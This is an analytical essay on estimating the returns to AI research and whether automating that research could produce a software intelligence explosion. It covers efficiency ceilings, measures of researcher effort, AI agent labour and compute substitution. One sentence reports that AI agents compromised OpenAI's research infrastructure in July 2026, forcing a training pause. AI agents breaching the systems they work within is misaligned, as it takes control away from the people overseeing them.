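Suppose pretraining and reinforcement learning each take 50 chip-hours, and AI makes only the reinforcement learning more efficient. Doubling its efficiency cuts the total from 100 chip-hours to 75. A second doubling cuts it to 62.5 and a third to 56.25. Further doublings can't bring it below 50.

When costs add, A grows at the average of the parts' growth rates, weighted by each part's share of the current cost. If one part improves by 0.6 log points a year and the other by 0.2, and each accounts for half the cost, A grows by 0.4 log points a year. With effort growing at 0.86, r is 0.47. Adding the two rates, as if the gains multiplied, would give 0.93. The true r then falls as the slower part makes up a growing share of the cost. After five years that share is 88 percent and r is 0.29.

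Cunningham and colleagues use this case to explain why AI progress might come in "growth spurts". In their model, overall efficiency depends on two algorithms, and AI helps improve only one of them. Progress on that one makes AI more capable, which speeds up further progress on it. This acceleration can look like the beginning of an explosion, but it stops if the other algorithm comes to account for most of the cost.

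For fully automated research, their condition takes a simple form in the notation of the law of motion. Let s be the share of the cost that the AI-improved part accounts for. When that part becomes 1 percent more efficient, three things happen to the growth rate of A:

- The extra AI labour raises it by λs percent.
- Diminishing returns lower it by β percent.
- The part's smaller share of the cost lowers it by (1 − s) percent.

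Growth accelerates only if the increase is larger than the two decreases combined, which requires:

s > (1 + β) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, r for the improving part is 1.5, well above the usual threshold. Yet overall progress accelerates only while that part accounts for more than 86 percent of the cost. If the part starts at 95 percent, the acceleration ends once the part is about 3.2 times as efficient as it was at the start. Since λ is at most one and β is positive, overall progress cannot accelerate this way if the part accounts for half the cost or less.

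A spurt also ends when it reaches a low ceiling, such as the one on throughput. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in speeding up inference or finding better prompting methods, and less in designing architectures. A spurt in throughput is therefore likely.

An estimate of r made during such a spurt would be especially misleading. If AI agents raised throughput growth in the worked example from 0.3 to 0.9 log points a year, while an effort series that counts only people kept growing at 0.86, the measured r would rise from 1.16 to 1.86. At that pace, throughput gains would run out after about a year, and r would then fall to 0.81.

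### Easy and hard improvements

Even without a physical ceiling, AI systems may run out of the improvements they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an AI agent works more cheaply but reaches only the lower ones. With h as the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree is:

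remaining = h · e^(−k_H·x_H − k_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−k_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and k_H and k_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose people find 63 percent of all apples with the first $1 million. The agent can reach only 40 percent of the apples, but it finds those five times as fast. With $100,000, the agent finds 16 percent of all apples and people find 10 percent. The two are equal at about $440,000. With $1 million, the agent has found almost all of its 40 percent, while people have found 63 percent.

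The cheapest plan is to spend about $196,000 on the agent, which picks a quarter of the apples, and the rest on people. Without the agent, that quarter would have cost $288,000. However long the agent runs, it never replaces more than $510,000 of human work, so running it twice does not double its contribution. In April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated that agents could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to well-optimized algorithms.

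Standard models treat better AI as a lasting boost to the rate of research. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead produces a jump in efficiency, and people then continue to improve efficiency at the same proportional rate as before. When Cunningham and Shetty translate this model into the law of motion, the returns to human effort are constant, as the law assumes, but the returns to agent effort decline. An r measured from decades of human research would therefore overstate what a fixed generation of agents could do alone.

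Successive generations can still sustain their own progress if better software lets the next agent reach higher. The condition in the model is:

density of apples at the agent's current height × height gained per unit of apples > 1

Suppose the second number is 2. Where the density is 1, raising an agent's reach by 1 percent of the tree's height lets its successor reach a further 2 percent, and the gains grow with each generation. Where the density is 0.4, the successor gains only 0.8 percent, and progress fades unless people supply more improvements. So a feedback loop could start in a dense part of the tree and stall in a sparse one.

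The low apples include both throughput gains and better learning methods, as Cunningham and Shetty's examples of improvements found by AI show. One system made a kernel used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold more than 15 percent faster than the best human versions. Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried about 700 changes to a small language model over two days and kept about 20, many of them adjustments to the optimizer and other learning-method settings. Together, the changes it kept cut the time to reach GPT-2's performance by about 11 percent. So an analyst can't find the agent's limit just by separating throughput from learning methods.

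The model covers agents that work alone but not those that help people work faster, and it leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Its equations also treat the stock of apples as fixed, although Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that each human discovery makes new improvements available to agents. They expect overall progress to look smooth for these reasons and because companies release new models often.

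### The general condition for linked research

The sum and the weighted sum are special cases of a condition from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. They model an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one can make research in the others more productive. Applying the condition requires one number for each pair of sectors: the percentage by which a 1 percent higher level in one raises the amount of improvement per year in the other. For the worked example, with λ at 0.5, these numbers are:

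| | 1% more throughput | 1% better learning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in throughput | +0.07% | +0.50% |
| Yearly improvement in learning methods | +0.50% | +0.89% |

The off-diagonal entries measure the effect of extra AI labour. The diagonal entries also include the effect of diminishing returns within each sector. Both diagonal entries are below one, so neither kind of research would accelerate by itself.

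To find the effect of both improving together, we look for a mix of gains that the table scales up without changing its proportions. Here that mix is 1 percent more throughput for every 2.1 percent of better learning methods. It raises the yearly improvements by 1.12 and 2.37 percent, both 1.12 times the original mix. This factor is the table's dominant eigenvalue, and growth accelerates if it exceeds one. In the two-factor case, this happens exactly when a · r_U + b · r_M exceeds one. Once throughput hits its ceiling, only the entry of 0.89 remains, and progress slows.

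The general condition is useful when the links are less symmetrical. If training kernels speed up only experiments, and inference kernels only add AI researchers, the two can be treated as separate sectors with their own entries. Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. That scenario is broader than a software intelligence explosion because it includes progress outside software.

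### Limits on learning methods, and room that reopens

r_M is the long-run value only if learning methods have no ceiling of their own, and they may well have one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that explosive growth can be the early part of an S-curve, which levels off as efficiency approaches a limit. If learning methods follow such a curve, any value of r_M, including 0.81, applies only until efficiency nears that limit.

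The two ceilings are probably far apart. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI automates the research. That is 14 to 37 log points, of which training throughput at 40 percent utilization could contribute 0.92, or between 2 and 7 percent. The range is an assumption, but even if the limit were three orders of magnitude, 6 of the 6.9 log points would still come from learning methods.

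Ord adds that AI improves itself in rounds, for example by training a successor, so efficiency can become infinite in finite time only if the rounds get shorter without end. Faster code can shorten them, but a 2.5-fold gain in throughput cuts the computing time of a training run by at most 60 percent. This makes the infinite values in the simple equation even less realistic, but the threshold for r still matters because growth can be faster than exponential even with rounds of constant length.

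Another objection is that the room for throughput gains keeps reopening, because engineers have to optimize their code again for each new generation of chips. Suppose each generation lasts two years and engineers raise its utilization from 30 to 45 percent. An analyst who adds up the gains within each generation finds throughput growing by 0.2 log points a year indefinitely, although utilization never exceeds 45 percent. With effort growing by 0.86 log points a year, this adds 0.24 to r. These gains are real and can continue as long as new chips arrive, but on a fixed stock of chips they stop after at most 0.8 log points. The historical rate is therefore weak evidence about a software intelligence explosion.

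New learning methods also create new room for faster code, as Muon did in the NanoGPT speedrun. The faster code mostly recovers speed lost to the new method, so it does not raise the ceiling on throughput. Learning methods can therefore keep saving chip-hours at the rate given by r_M only if someone keeps rewriting the kernels for them. Otherwise, utilization would fall with each new architecture, and part of the saving in operations would not reduce chip-hours.

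The table lists the errors by the direction in which they move r and the period in which they matter.

| Error | Resulting estimate of r | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating a mixed estimate past the throughput ceiling | too high; 1.16 instead of 0.81 in the example | after the room runs out, in about three years from 40% utilization |
| Counting operations only | too low; 0.81 instead of 1.16 | until the room runs out |
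| Giving full weight to throughput gains that add little AI labour | too high | while throughput is growing |
| Ignoring improvements in the quality of AI researchers | too low | for as long as learning methods improve |
| Adding the growth rates of parts whose costs add | too high | from the start, and more so as the slower part dominates |
| Measuring during a growth spurt | too high | once the spurt ends |
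| Applying the returns to human research to agents with limited reach | too high | until agents can find the harder improvements |
| Treating repeated tuning for new chips as possible on old ones | too high | once code for the existing chips nears its limit |
| Ignoring limits on parallel research | too high as a guide to acceleration | once AI researchers outgrow the means of coordinating them |

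## Measuring researcher effort

The growth rate of research effort is the denominator of r, so overstating it makes r too low and understating it makes r too high. No laboratory publishes a count of the people who improve its software, so analysts rely on substitutes whose growth rates differ by more than a factor of five. The table divides Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth, 0.92 log points a year, by each of these growth rates.

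| Measure of effort | Yearly growth factor | Log points per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 1.23 | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| Authors of papers on computer vision with deep learning | 1.9 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| Software researchers, inferred by Davidson and colleagues | 2.1 | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| OpenAI staff | 2.3 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Tadepalli's central value | 2.4 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
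| Staff of AI laboratories since ChatGPT | 2.4 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Staff of leading laboratories, top of Epoch AI's range | 3.0 | 1.10 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI staff and computing power combined | 3.2 | 1.15 | 0.80 |

With this numerator, r equals one if effort grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew twofold to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, which gives an r of 1.33 to 0.84.

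Tadepalli draws effort growth from a range of 0.64 to 1.15 and finds that knowing effort growth exactly would remove 11 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, far less than the 45 percent for efficiency growth. Only the top of that range comes from an estimate, and Tadepalli set the bottom by mirroring the top around the central value. The sector-wide rate of 0.21 is far below the range. Effort growth would account for more of the variance if the simulation also included uncertainty about whom to count as a researcher.

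### Authors and papers

Erdil and colleagues count unique authors in OpenAlex, a public database of research publications that assigns topics to each paper. For computer vision, they require a paper to have both the computer vision and deep learning topics. For three other fields, they require only one topic. Dividing each field's efficiency growth by their simple estimate of r gives the growth in its number of authors.

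| Field | Efficiency growth | r by simple division | Implied growth in authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 1.66 | 0.46 |
| SAT solvers | 0.35 | 4.17 | 0.08 |
| Linear programming | 0.11 | 1.51 | 0.07 |

Efficiency grew more than eight times as fast in computer vision as in linear programming, but the two have almost the same r because the number of authors in computer vision also grew about nine times as fast. SAT solvers have the highest r of the four mainly because their number of authors grew by only 9 percent a year.

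Author counts cover universities and companies but leave out engineers who never publish. They also give a student with one paper the same weight as someone who works on the subject full time. Ho and Whitfill count papers instead, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. Using the same two topics, they get a central estimate of r for computer vision of 1.26, compared with 1.44 from the full statistical model of Erdil and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89. If that figure can be treated as a simple ratio, it implies that papers on language processing with deep learning grew by 0.5 to 0.6 log points a year.

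Measured growth in researcher effort also depends on which topics the count includes. When a vision researcher switches from older methods to neural networks, the number of deep-learning authors rises, but the number of vision researchers stays the same. Counting deep-learning authors is correct if the numerator measures the efficiency of neural networks, but not if it measures progress in recognizing images by any method. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow counts often grow much faster than broad ones while a field is new, because they start from a lower base. Pairing a narrow count with a broad efficiency series therefore makes r too low.

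### Staff at the laboratories

Staff counts are the closest measure of the people who build frontier models. Ho and Whitfill put the growth of OpenAI's staff since November 2022 at 0.85 log points a year, and Davidson and colleagues derive 0.88 for AI laboratories from Epoch AI's data. Tadepalli averages the two. Davidson and colleagues also give a lower figure, 0.74, for software researchers, but they inferred it from their model's settings rather than from a headcount. The OpenAI figure is uncertain too, because Ho and Whitfill also write that AI companies are "almost doubling" their staff each year, which would mean growth of slightly less than 0.69 and an r above 1.33.

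All these headcounts except the inferred one include salespeople, lawyers and operations staff. Suppose half of a company's employees do research, and in one year the researchers double while everyone else triples. Total staff grow 2.5-fold, which gives an r of 1.00, but using only the researchers' growth of 0.69 log points gives 1.33. A company with a newly popular product is likely to hire this way, so total headcount probably makes r too low. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority and to list researchers and engineers separately, which would remove most of this error.

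A company can also grow without adding anyone to the field, as when OpenAI hires a researcher from Google. This may partly explain why sector-wide research and engineering staff grow by only about 23 percent a year. Tadepalli gives no source for that number, and such a broad count may include many people whose work never reaches a frontier model.

The right boundary depends on how freely ideas move between laboratories. The sector-wide count would be right if every laboratory learned of every improvement at once, because all of the sector's researchers would then contribute to each laboratory's efficiency. If laboratories kept all their methods secret, only a laboratory's own staff would contribute to its efficiency. In practice, ideas spread only partly, so the 4.4 at the top of the table is better read as an extreme case than as a rival estimate.

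### Spending divided by wages

Economists often estimate research effort from spending instead of counting researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the study behind the estimate of 0.32 for the American economy. According to Erdil and colleagues, it divides national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. By this measure, effort grew by 5.15 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 and productivity by 1.41 percent, a ratio of 0.27.

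Dividing payroll by a general wage counts someone who earns twice the average as two researchers. This corrects for differences in skill as long as pay reflects skill, but competition for a small number of AI specialists can raise their pay without making them any better. Suppose a laboratory's payroll for researchers triples in a year, while a given researcher's pay rises by 30 percent. The laboratory then has 2.3 times as much research labour, an increase of 0.84 log points, and a numerator of 0.92 gives an r of 1.10. An analyst who divides by general graduate wages, which rose by perhaps 4 percent, calculates effort growth of 1.06 log points and an r of 0.87.

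The same approach can cover everything a laboratory buys for research:

growth of effort = growth of research spending − growth of input prices

Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, because the price of computing falls quickly and wages do not. Dividing a budget that includes chips by wages alone would understate how much more the money buys each year, making the estimate of r too high. They suggest that laboratories publish their total research spending and their own price index.

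Guzey and colleagues (2021) objected that the findings of Bloom and colleagues change under reasonable alternative measures of effort, especially for Moore's law. Erdil and colleagues found support for this when they fitted the law of motion to the same national data. A version in which research effort has no effect on productivity did only slightly worse, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Effort did have a significant effect for the chess program Stockfish, where they measured it by the number of tests run on new versions. They think an effort measure should at least pass this significance test before anyone relies on it for forecasts. Nobody can run the test properly for language models, because the efficiency series consists of little more than an average growth rate.

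Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because it depends on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up all the relevant work.

### Ideas from outside the count

Language models also depend on research from other fields. The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of them, uses residual connections, which let information skip a layer of the network. Ho and Whitfill note that this idea draws heavily on computer vision research. A count of language-processing papers leaves out the vision researchers who contributed to it, and a count of one company's staff leaves out the academics whose methods the company uses.

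Leaving out this work biases r only if the outside effort grows at a different rate. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in academia than at AI companies, in which case counting academics would raise r. Suppose outsiders account for 40 percent of the effective effort behind a laboratory's progress and grow by 0.21 log points a year, while its own staff grow by 0.86. Effort then grows by:

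0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.60

With a numerator of 0.92, r is 1.53 instead of 1.07.

The higher figure does not necessarily make an explosion more likely. If AI takes over the outsiders' work as well, 1.53 is the number to compare with the threshold of one. If AI replaces only the laboratory's own staff, and outside ideas keep arriving at the old rate, each doubling of the laboratory's effort adds only 0.6 doublings to the total. The number to compare is then 1.53 times 0.6, or 0.92, which is below the threshold. So an analyst who adds outside researchers to the denominator also has to decide whether AI would replace them.

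### Changes in quality

Measuring effort by headcount assumes that all researchers are equally productive. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who argue that the next researcher hired may be less productive than the average one, and that dividing by wages may not fully correct for this. If staff grow 2.3-fold in a year and the newcomers are 70 percent as productive as existing staff, effort grows only 1.91-fold. A numerator of 0.92 then gives an r of 1.42, compared with 1.10 using headcount.

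The error continues only if each year's new hires are less capable than the average researcher at that time. A company that becomes rich and famous may instead attract better researchers than it could before, in which case effort grows faster than headcount and the estimate of r is too high. Published staff counts don't show which has happened.

### Matching people to gains

Even an accurate count gives the wrong answer if it covers different work from the efficiency series. A laboratory's staff includes the engineers who write kernels and keep the chips running, for example, but operation counts leave out their gains. If the staff grow 2.3-fold in a year while the share working on learning methods falls from 50 to 40 percent, the effort on learning methods grows by:

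2.3 × 0.40 / 0.50 = 1.84

The matching count grew by 0.61 log points, compared with 0.83 for the whole staff. Dividing the 0.99 for pretraining by each gives an r of 1.62 with the matching count and 1.19 with the whole staff. If the share of staff working on pretraining had risen instead of fallen, using the whole-staff count would make r too high.

Which staff to count depends on the numerator. An estimate based on operation counts should include only the people who work on architectures, training methods and data, not kernel and serving engineers. An estimate based on prices should include those engineers too. If a laboratory publishes only its total headcount, the best option is to calculate r for several plausible changes in the share. A falling share cannot bias the estimate forever, but a fall of 20 percent a year could bias it over the few years that most staff series cover.

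The efficiency and effort data should also cover the same years. The pretraining series covers 2012 to 2023, but the staff counts start in late 2022, so dividing one by the other compares periods that overlap by about a year. Tadepalli acknowledges a similar mismatch for the price series, which runs from April 2024 to November 2025. If effort grew more slowly before ChatGPT than after it, pairing the older efficiency series with recent staff growth makes r too low. The author count for computer vision covers most of the right years, and its growth of 0.64 would give an r of about 1.55 for the pretraining series. That count covers the wrong field, however, so this only roughly indicates how large the error could be.

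### AI labour as an uncounted input

Headcounts leave out research done by AI systems. This made little difference in the years most estimates cover, and Tadepalli treats effort and staff as equal because AI did only a small share of research at the time. By mid-2026, that assumption was no longer safe for the leading laboratories.

*GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a family of models, reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run coding agents for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The number of tokens that agents used had grown about 22-fold, although this includes teams outside research. OpenAI cautions that such numbers do not by themselves measure research progress.

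A share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1 percent or less, and its effect on total effort depends on where it ended. Suppose it rose from 0.1 to 10 percent of research compute over the six months while total research compute stayed the same. Weighting the growth by the share at each moment gives a contribution of 0.10 log points. Multiplying the final share by the full growth of 4.6 log points would give 0.46 and overstate the contribution almost fivefold. Because total compute was fixed, the added chips must also have been taken from other uses. If they previously ran experiments, effort rises only to the extent that the agents' work is worth more than the experiments it displaced.

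Cunningham and colleagues take the 100-fold increase to mean that effort is now growing much faster than before. They still assume that effort triples each year, partly because no laboratory has published the share of its research spending that goes to inference.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, comes closer to measuring labour. Until June, the company's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they supplied 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These two dollar figures imply a mean of at least $940 a day, since the top tenth contribute at least $700 to the mean and the next four tenths at least $240.

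An agent's running time is a poor measure of useful work. If an hour of it contributed as much as an hour of a researcher's time, total effort would be 4.1 times what people supply alone, but if it contributed a tenth as much, total effort would be 1.3 times. OpenAI also reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

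Anthropic has published a task-based measure of how far AI has automated its model research. Tadepalli writes that Favaro and Wright (2026) divided this research into 378 categories, weighted each by the time staff spend on it, and rated its degree of automation. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If people spend the time they save on the other 74 percent, and the mix of tasks stays the same, output can rise by at most a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. The true gain would be smaller because people still supervise the work that Claude leads. It could be larger if laboratories do much more of the automated work and this partly substitutes for other kinds.

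The table compares these measures with others that Cunningham and colleagues collected. It shows how much larger total effort would be than human effort alone if one took each measure literally.

| Measure | Effort relative to people alone | Log points |
|---|---|---|
| Work led by Claude at Anthropic, August 2026 | up to 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Technical workers' own estimates, METR survey, early 2026 | 1.4–2 | 0.34–0.69 |
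| Anthropic staff's own estimates, April 2026 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Agent running time at OpenAI, August 2026 | 4.1 | 1.41 |
| Lines of code per Anthropic engineer, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 | 2.08 |

The lowest and highest values differ by almost 1.8 log points, about twice a normal year's growth in staff. The code count is probably the least reliable, because agents can write many more lines without producing more improvements.

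METR studied the question by looking at results. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

Assuming that efficiency sped up as much as performance on these tasks did, the law of motion can convert this into effort. Growth is proportional to E^λ, so doubling growth takes twice as much effort if λ is one and four times as much if λ is 0.5, on top of the increase needed to keep growth steady. Most of the multipliers in the table fall outside that range or at its edges, which is unsurprising because they relate only loosely to effort. METR's estimate also cannot help us choose among them, because λ is unknown.

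### Why the simple ratio fails for 2026

One might hope to repair the estimate for 2026 by adding AI labour to the denominator. This does not work, even with a perfect measure of AI labour, because dividing the two growth rates gives r only under balanced growth. When growth is changing, the law of motion implies:

growth rate of g = λ × (growth rate of effort) − β × g

Here g is the growth rate of efficiency. The left side is zero under balanced growth but becomes large when AI agents suddenly add a great deal of effort. Efficiency starts to grow faster, but takes years to reach the rate that would balance the new growth in effort.

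A hypothetical laboratory has a true r of 1.07 and a β of 0.5. Its staff has been growing by 0.86 log points a year and its efficiency by 0.92. Over the next year, staff growth continues unchanged, while AI agents steadily raise total effort to five times what the staff alone would supply. Efficiency growth nearly doubles by the end of the year, from 0.92 to 1.76 log points a year, and the total efficiency gain over the year is 1.34 log points.

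| Effort counted | Growth over the year | Estimated r | True r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0.86 | 1.56 | 1.07 |
| Staff and AI agents | 2.47 | 0.54 | 1.07 |

Leaving out the agents makes the estimate of r too high because the denominator omits most of the new effort, while counting them correctly makes it too low because most of the resulting gains have not yet occurred. If effort kept growing at 2.47 log points a year, efficiency growth would eventually approach 2.64 and the estimate that includes agents would approach the true value, but few laboratories could sustain that growth for long. Using data from such a year therefore requires estimating λ and β separately.

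In real laboratories, an improvement that an agent finds in August may also take months to reach a released model, so an efficiency series based on released models can miss it until then. Research can also stop for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of finding ideas. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. An effort series based on agents' running time would not reflect the lost experiments. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since records began in January 2025, but the company had much more computing power by then, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to AI agents.

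### AI effort on work that is easy to check

Agents concentrate their effort on some parts of research. In January 2026, agents at OpenAI spent most of their tokens on code for research and infrastructure. By August their use had grown in every category, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning still made up very little of it. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scores on OpenAI's internal tests rose from 29 to 61 percent for writing kernels and from 50 to 68 percent for debugging research systems. The larger gain was in writing kernels, which is easier to check, though scores on different tests are hard to compare.

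OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that serve OpenAI's models. This and the model's other kernel improvements cut the cost of serving by 20 percent. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on the small draft model used for speculative decoding, which made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient.

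A 20 percent cut in cost is 0.22 log points, about a quarter of a normal year's efficiency growth. A price series would include this gain if OpenAI passed it on to customers, but an operation count would not. If the whole gain appeared in the price series within one year, dividing it by staff growth of 0.86 would add 0.26 to r, even though AI did much of the work.

The opposite error occurs when an analyst counts all AI labour but uses an efficiency series that leaves out the gains from what the AI mostly worked on. Suppose learning methods improve by 0.7 log points a year and staff grow by 0.86, so that r for learning methods is 0.81. Half of the staff work on kernels and other easily checked problems, and in one year AI agents raise the effort on those problems fivefold without affecting the other half. Total effort is then three times what the staff alone would supply, so it grows by 1.96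 log points that year. Dividing the unchanged 0.7 by 1.96 gives an r of 0.36, even though research on learning methods has not changed.

Recording AI labour separately for each kind of work would prevent this error. Analysts could then compare throughput gains with the human and agent effort spent on throughput, and do the same for learning methods. OpenAI already classifies its agents' tokens by research activity, such as coding, planning or analysis, but these categories don't distinguish work on kernels from work on learning methods.

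Until laboratories publish such records, it is safer to estimate r from efficiency and staff data that both end by 2025. The median researcher at OpenAI still made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, so earlier staff numbers leave out relatively little AI labour.

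## Computing power as a research input

Researchers test most ideas about AI by training models, so how much they discover depends partly on experimental compute, the computing power used for research runs rather than final training runs or serving users. Computing power has grown faster than staff. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute grew by about 1.3 log points (3.7-fold) a year from late 2022, while its staff grew by 0.85 log points (2.3-fold) a year.

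Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone credits staff with improvements they found only because they had more chips. If efficiency triples each year and staff growth is 0.85, this method gives an r of 1.29. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour would grow while the stock of chips stayed the same, so the part of past progress that came from additional chips would not continue.

### Adding chips to the effort rate

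Economists often combine two inputs in what they call the Cobb-Douglas form:

E = K^ε · L^(1−ε)

K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which effort rises when experimental compute rises by 1 percent. In growth rates, this becomes:

growth rate of E = ε × (growth rate of K) + (1 − ε) × (growth rate of L)

Ho and Whitfill infer ε from OpenAI's budget. If a laboratory spends its money well, one more dollar buys the same amount of research whether it goes to chips or to salaries, because otherwise the laboratory would move money from one to the other. In that case, ε equals the share of research spending that goes to compute. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so the share was 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and adding their equity and other research costs, raises it to about 75 percent.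 Ho and Whitfill use the average, 0.67:

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Their figure for efficiency growth is 1.1 log points a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. Including chips lowers the estimate from well above one to slightly below it. The exact share matters little, since a share of 59 percent gives an r of 0.99 and a share of 75 percent gives 0.93.

The growth rate of compute matters more. The 1.3 is the growth rate of spending, and a dollar buys more computing power each year. If performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year, as in the hardware series discussed earlier, experimental compute grew by 1.56 log points a year and effort by 1.33, which lowers r to 0.83. A chip shortage would lower r further, because a laboratory that can't buy all the chips it wants gets more research from its last dollar of chips than from its last dollar of salaries, which makes ε higher than the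 budget share.

### Holding the stock of chips fixed

Now suppose AI does all the research and K stays constant. Labour rises in proportion to A, but effort rises only in proportion to A^0.33. The law of motion becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(0.33λ − β)

Growth speeds up only if 0.33 × r is above one, so r has to exceed 3. This correction lowers the estimate of r from 0.96 to 0.32, and Ho and Whitfill find that all their other corrected estimates are also below one. If β is 0.5 and efficiency is tripling each year at the moment of full automation, efficiency would grow about 22-fold over the next five years, compared with 243-fold if it kept tripling each year.

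The budget share affects this correction much more than it affects the effort rate. The corrected r is 0.40 when the share is 59 percent and 0.23 when it is 75 percent.

The correction works only for an r whose denominator includes compute. Multiplying the staff-only estimate of 1.29 by 0.33 gives 0.43, which is too high because the staff-only estimate is itself too high. Forecasters also need to check whether their model requires the corrected r. For example, Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion holds experimental compute constant and lets AI labour grow with software, so it requires an r that already includes the correction.

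Eth and Davidson make a smaller adjustment, based on judgement. They halve their best-guess range for r, from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2, when hardware stays fixed. Multiplying the original range by one third would instead give 0.33–1.33. Both adjusted ranges include 1, but most of the 0.33–1.33 range is below it.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Under this form, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers with no additional chips raises effort tenfold. The true figure could be much higher or lower, depending on the elasticity of substitution σ between compute and labour. Tadepalli's model applied the same measure to research tasks. Whitfill and Wu worked out what each value of σ would mean for an explosion, then tried to estimate σ for AI laboratories.

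The table gives their conditions in the notation of the law of motion, with compute starting at two thirds of research spending.

| Elasticity σ | Condition for an explosion on fixed chips | Effort after a thousandfold rise in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | r > 1 | about 170-fold |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | r > 3 | tenfold |
| 0 | β < 0 | unchanged |

The first condition holds for any σ above one and the last for any σ below one. With a negative β, each improvement would make the next one easier to find, and even a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so they see little chance of a software intelligence explosion if σ is below one.

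To estimate σ, they looked at how laboratories responded to changing prices. A firm that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose its inputs so that:

ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one firm in one year between 2014 and 2024. They estimated a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that researchers can easily replace compute. If the price of compute halved while wages stayed the same, a firm with this σ would use about six times as much compute per employee, while a firm with a σ of zero would not change the ratio.

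They then redefined the compute input as the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run, calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. Larger models may need larger experiments, so a firm with twice the research compute may be no better off if its best models have also doubled in size. With this definition, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but zero is well within the margin of error. If σ is zero, additional AI researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments at close to frontier scale.

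The two results differ because the prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and firms spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. Frontier-scale experiments became more expensive, because models grew faster than compute became cheaper. Firms still spent a growing share on experiments, as one would expect if staff can't replace them.

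The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they set it to one third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Every firm in the data could therefore always run the same number of frontier-scale experiments. Once the equation controls for training compute, the only variation left to explain is in headcount. The −0.10 estimate thus measures how headcount moved with prices and gives no direct evidence of how firms traded experiments against staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong if the one-third ratio has changed much.

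The estimate of 2.58 has problems too. If the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimate, yet it changes completely. The estimate also falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of one, while 2.58 is above it. With a standard error of about 0.1, the 0.89 estimate is also compatible with the Cobb-Douglas value of one.

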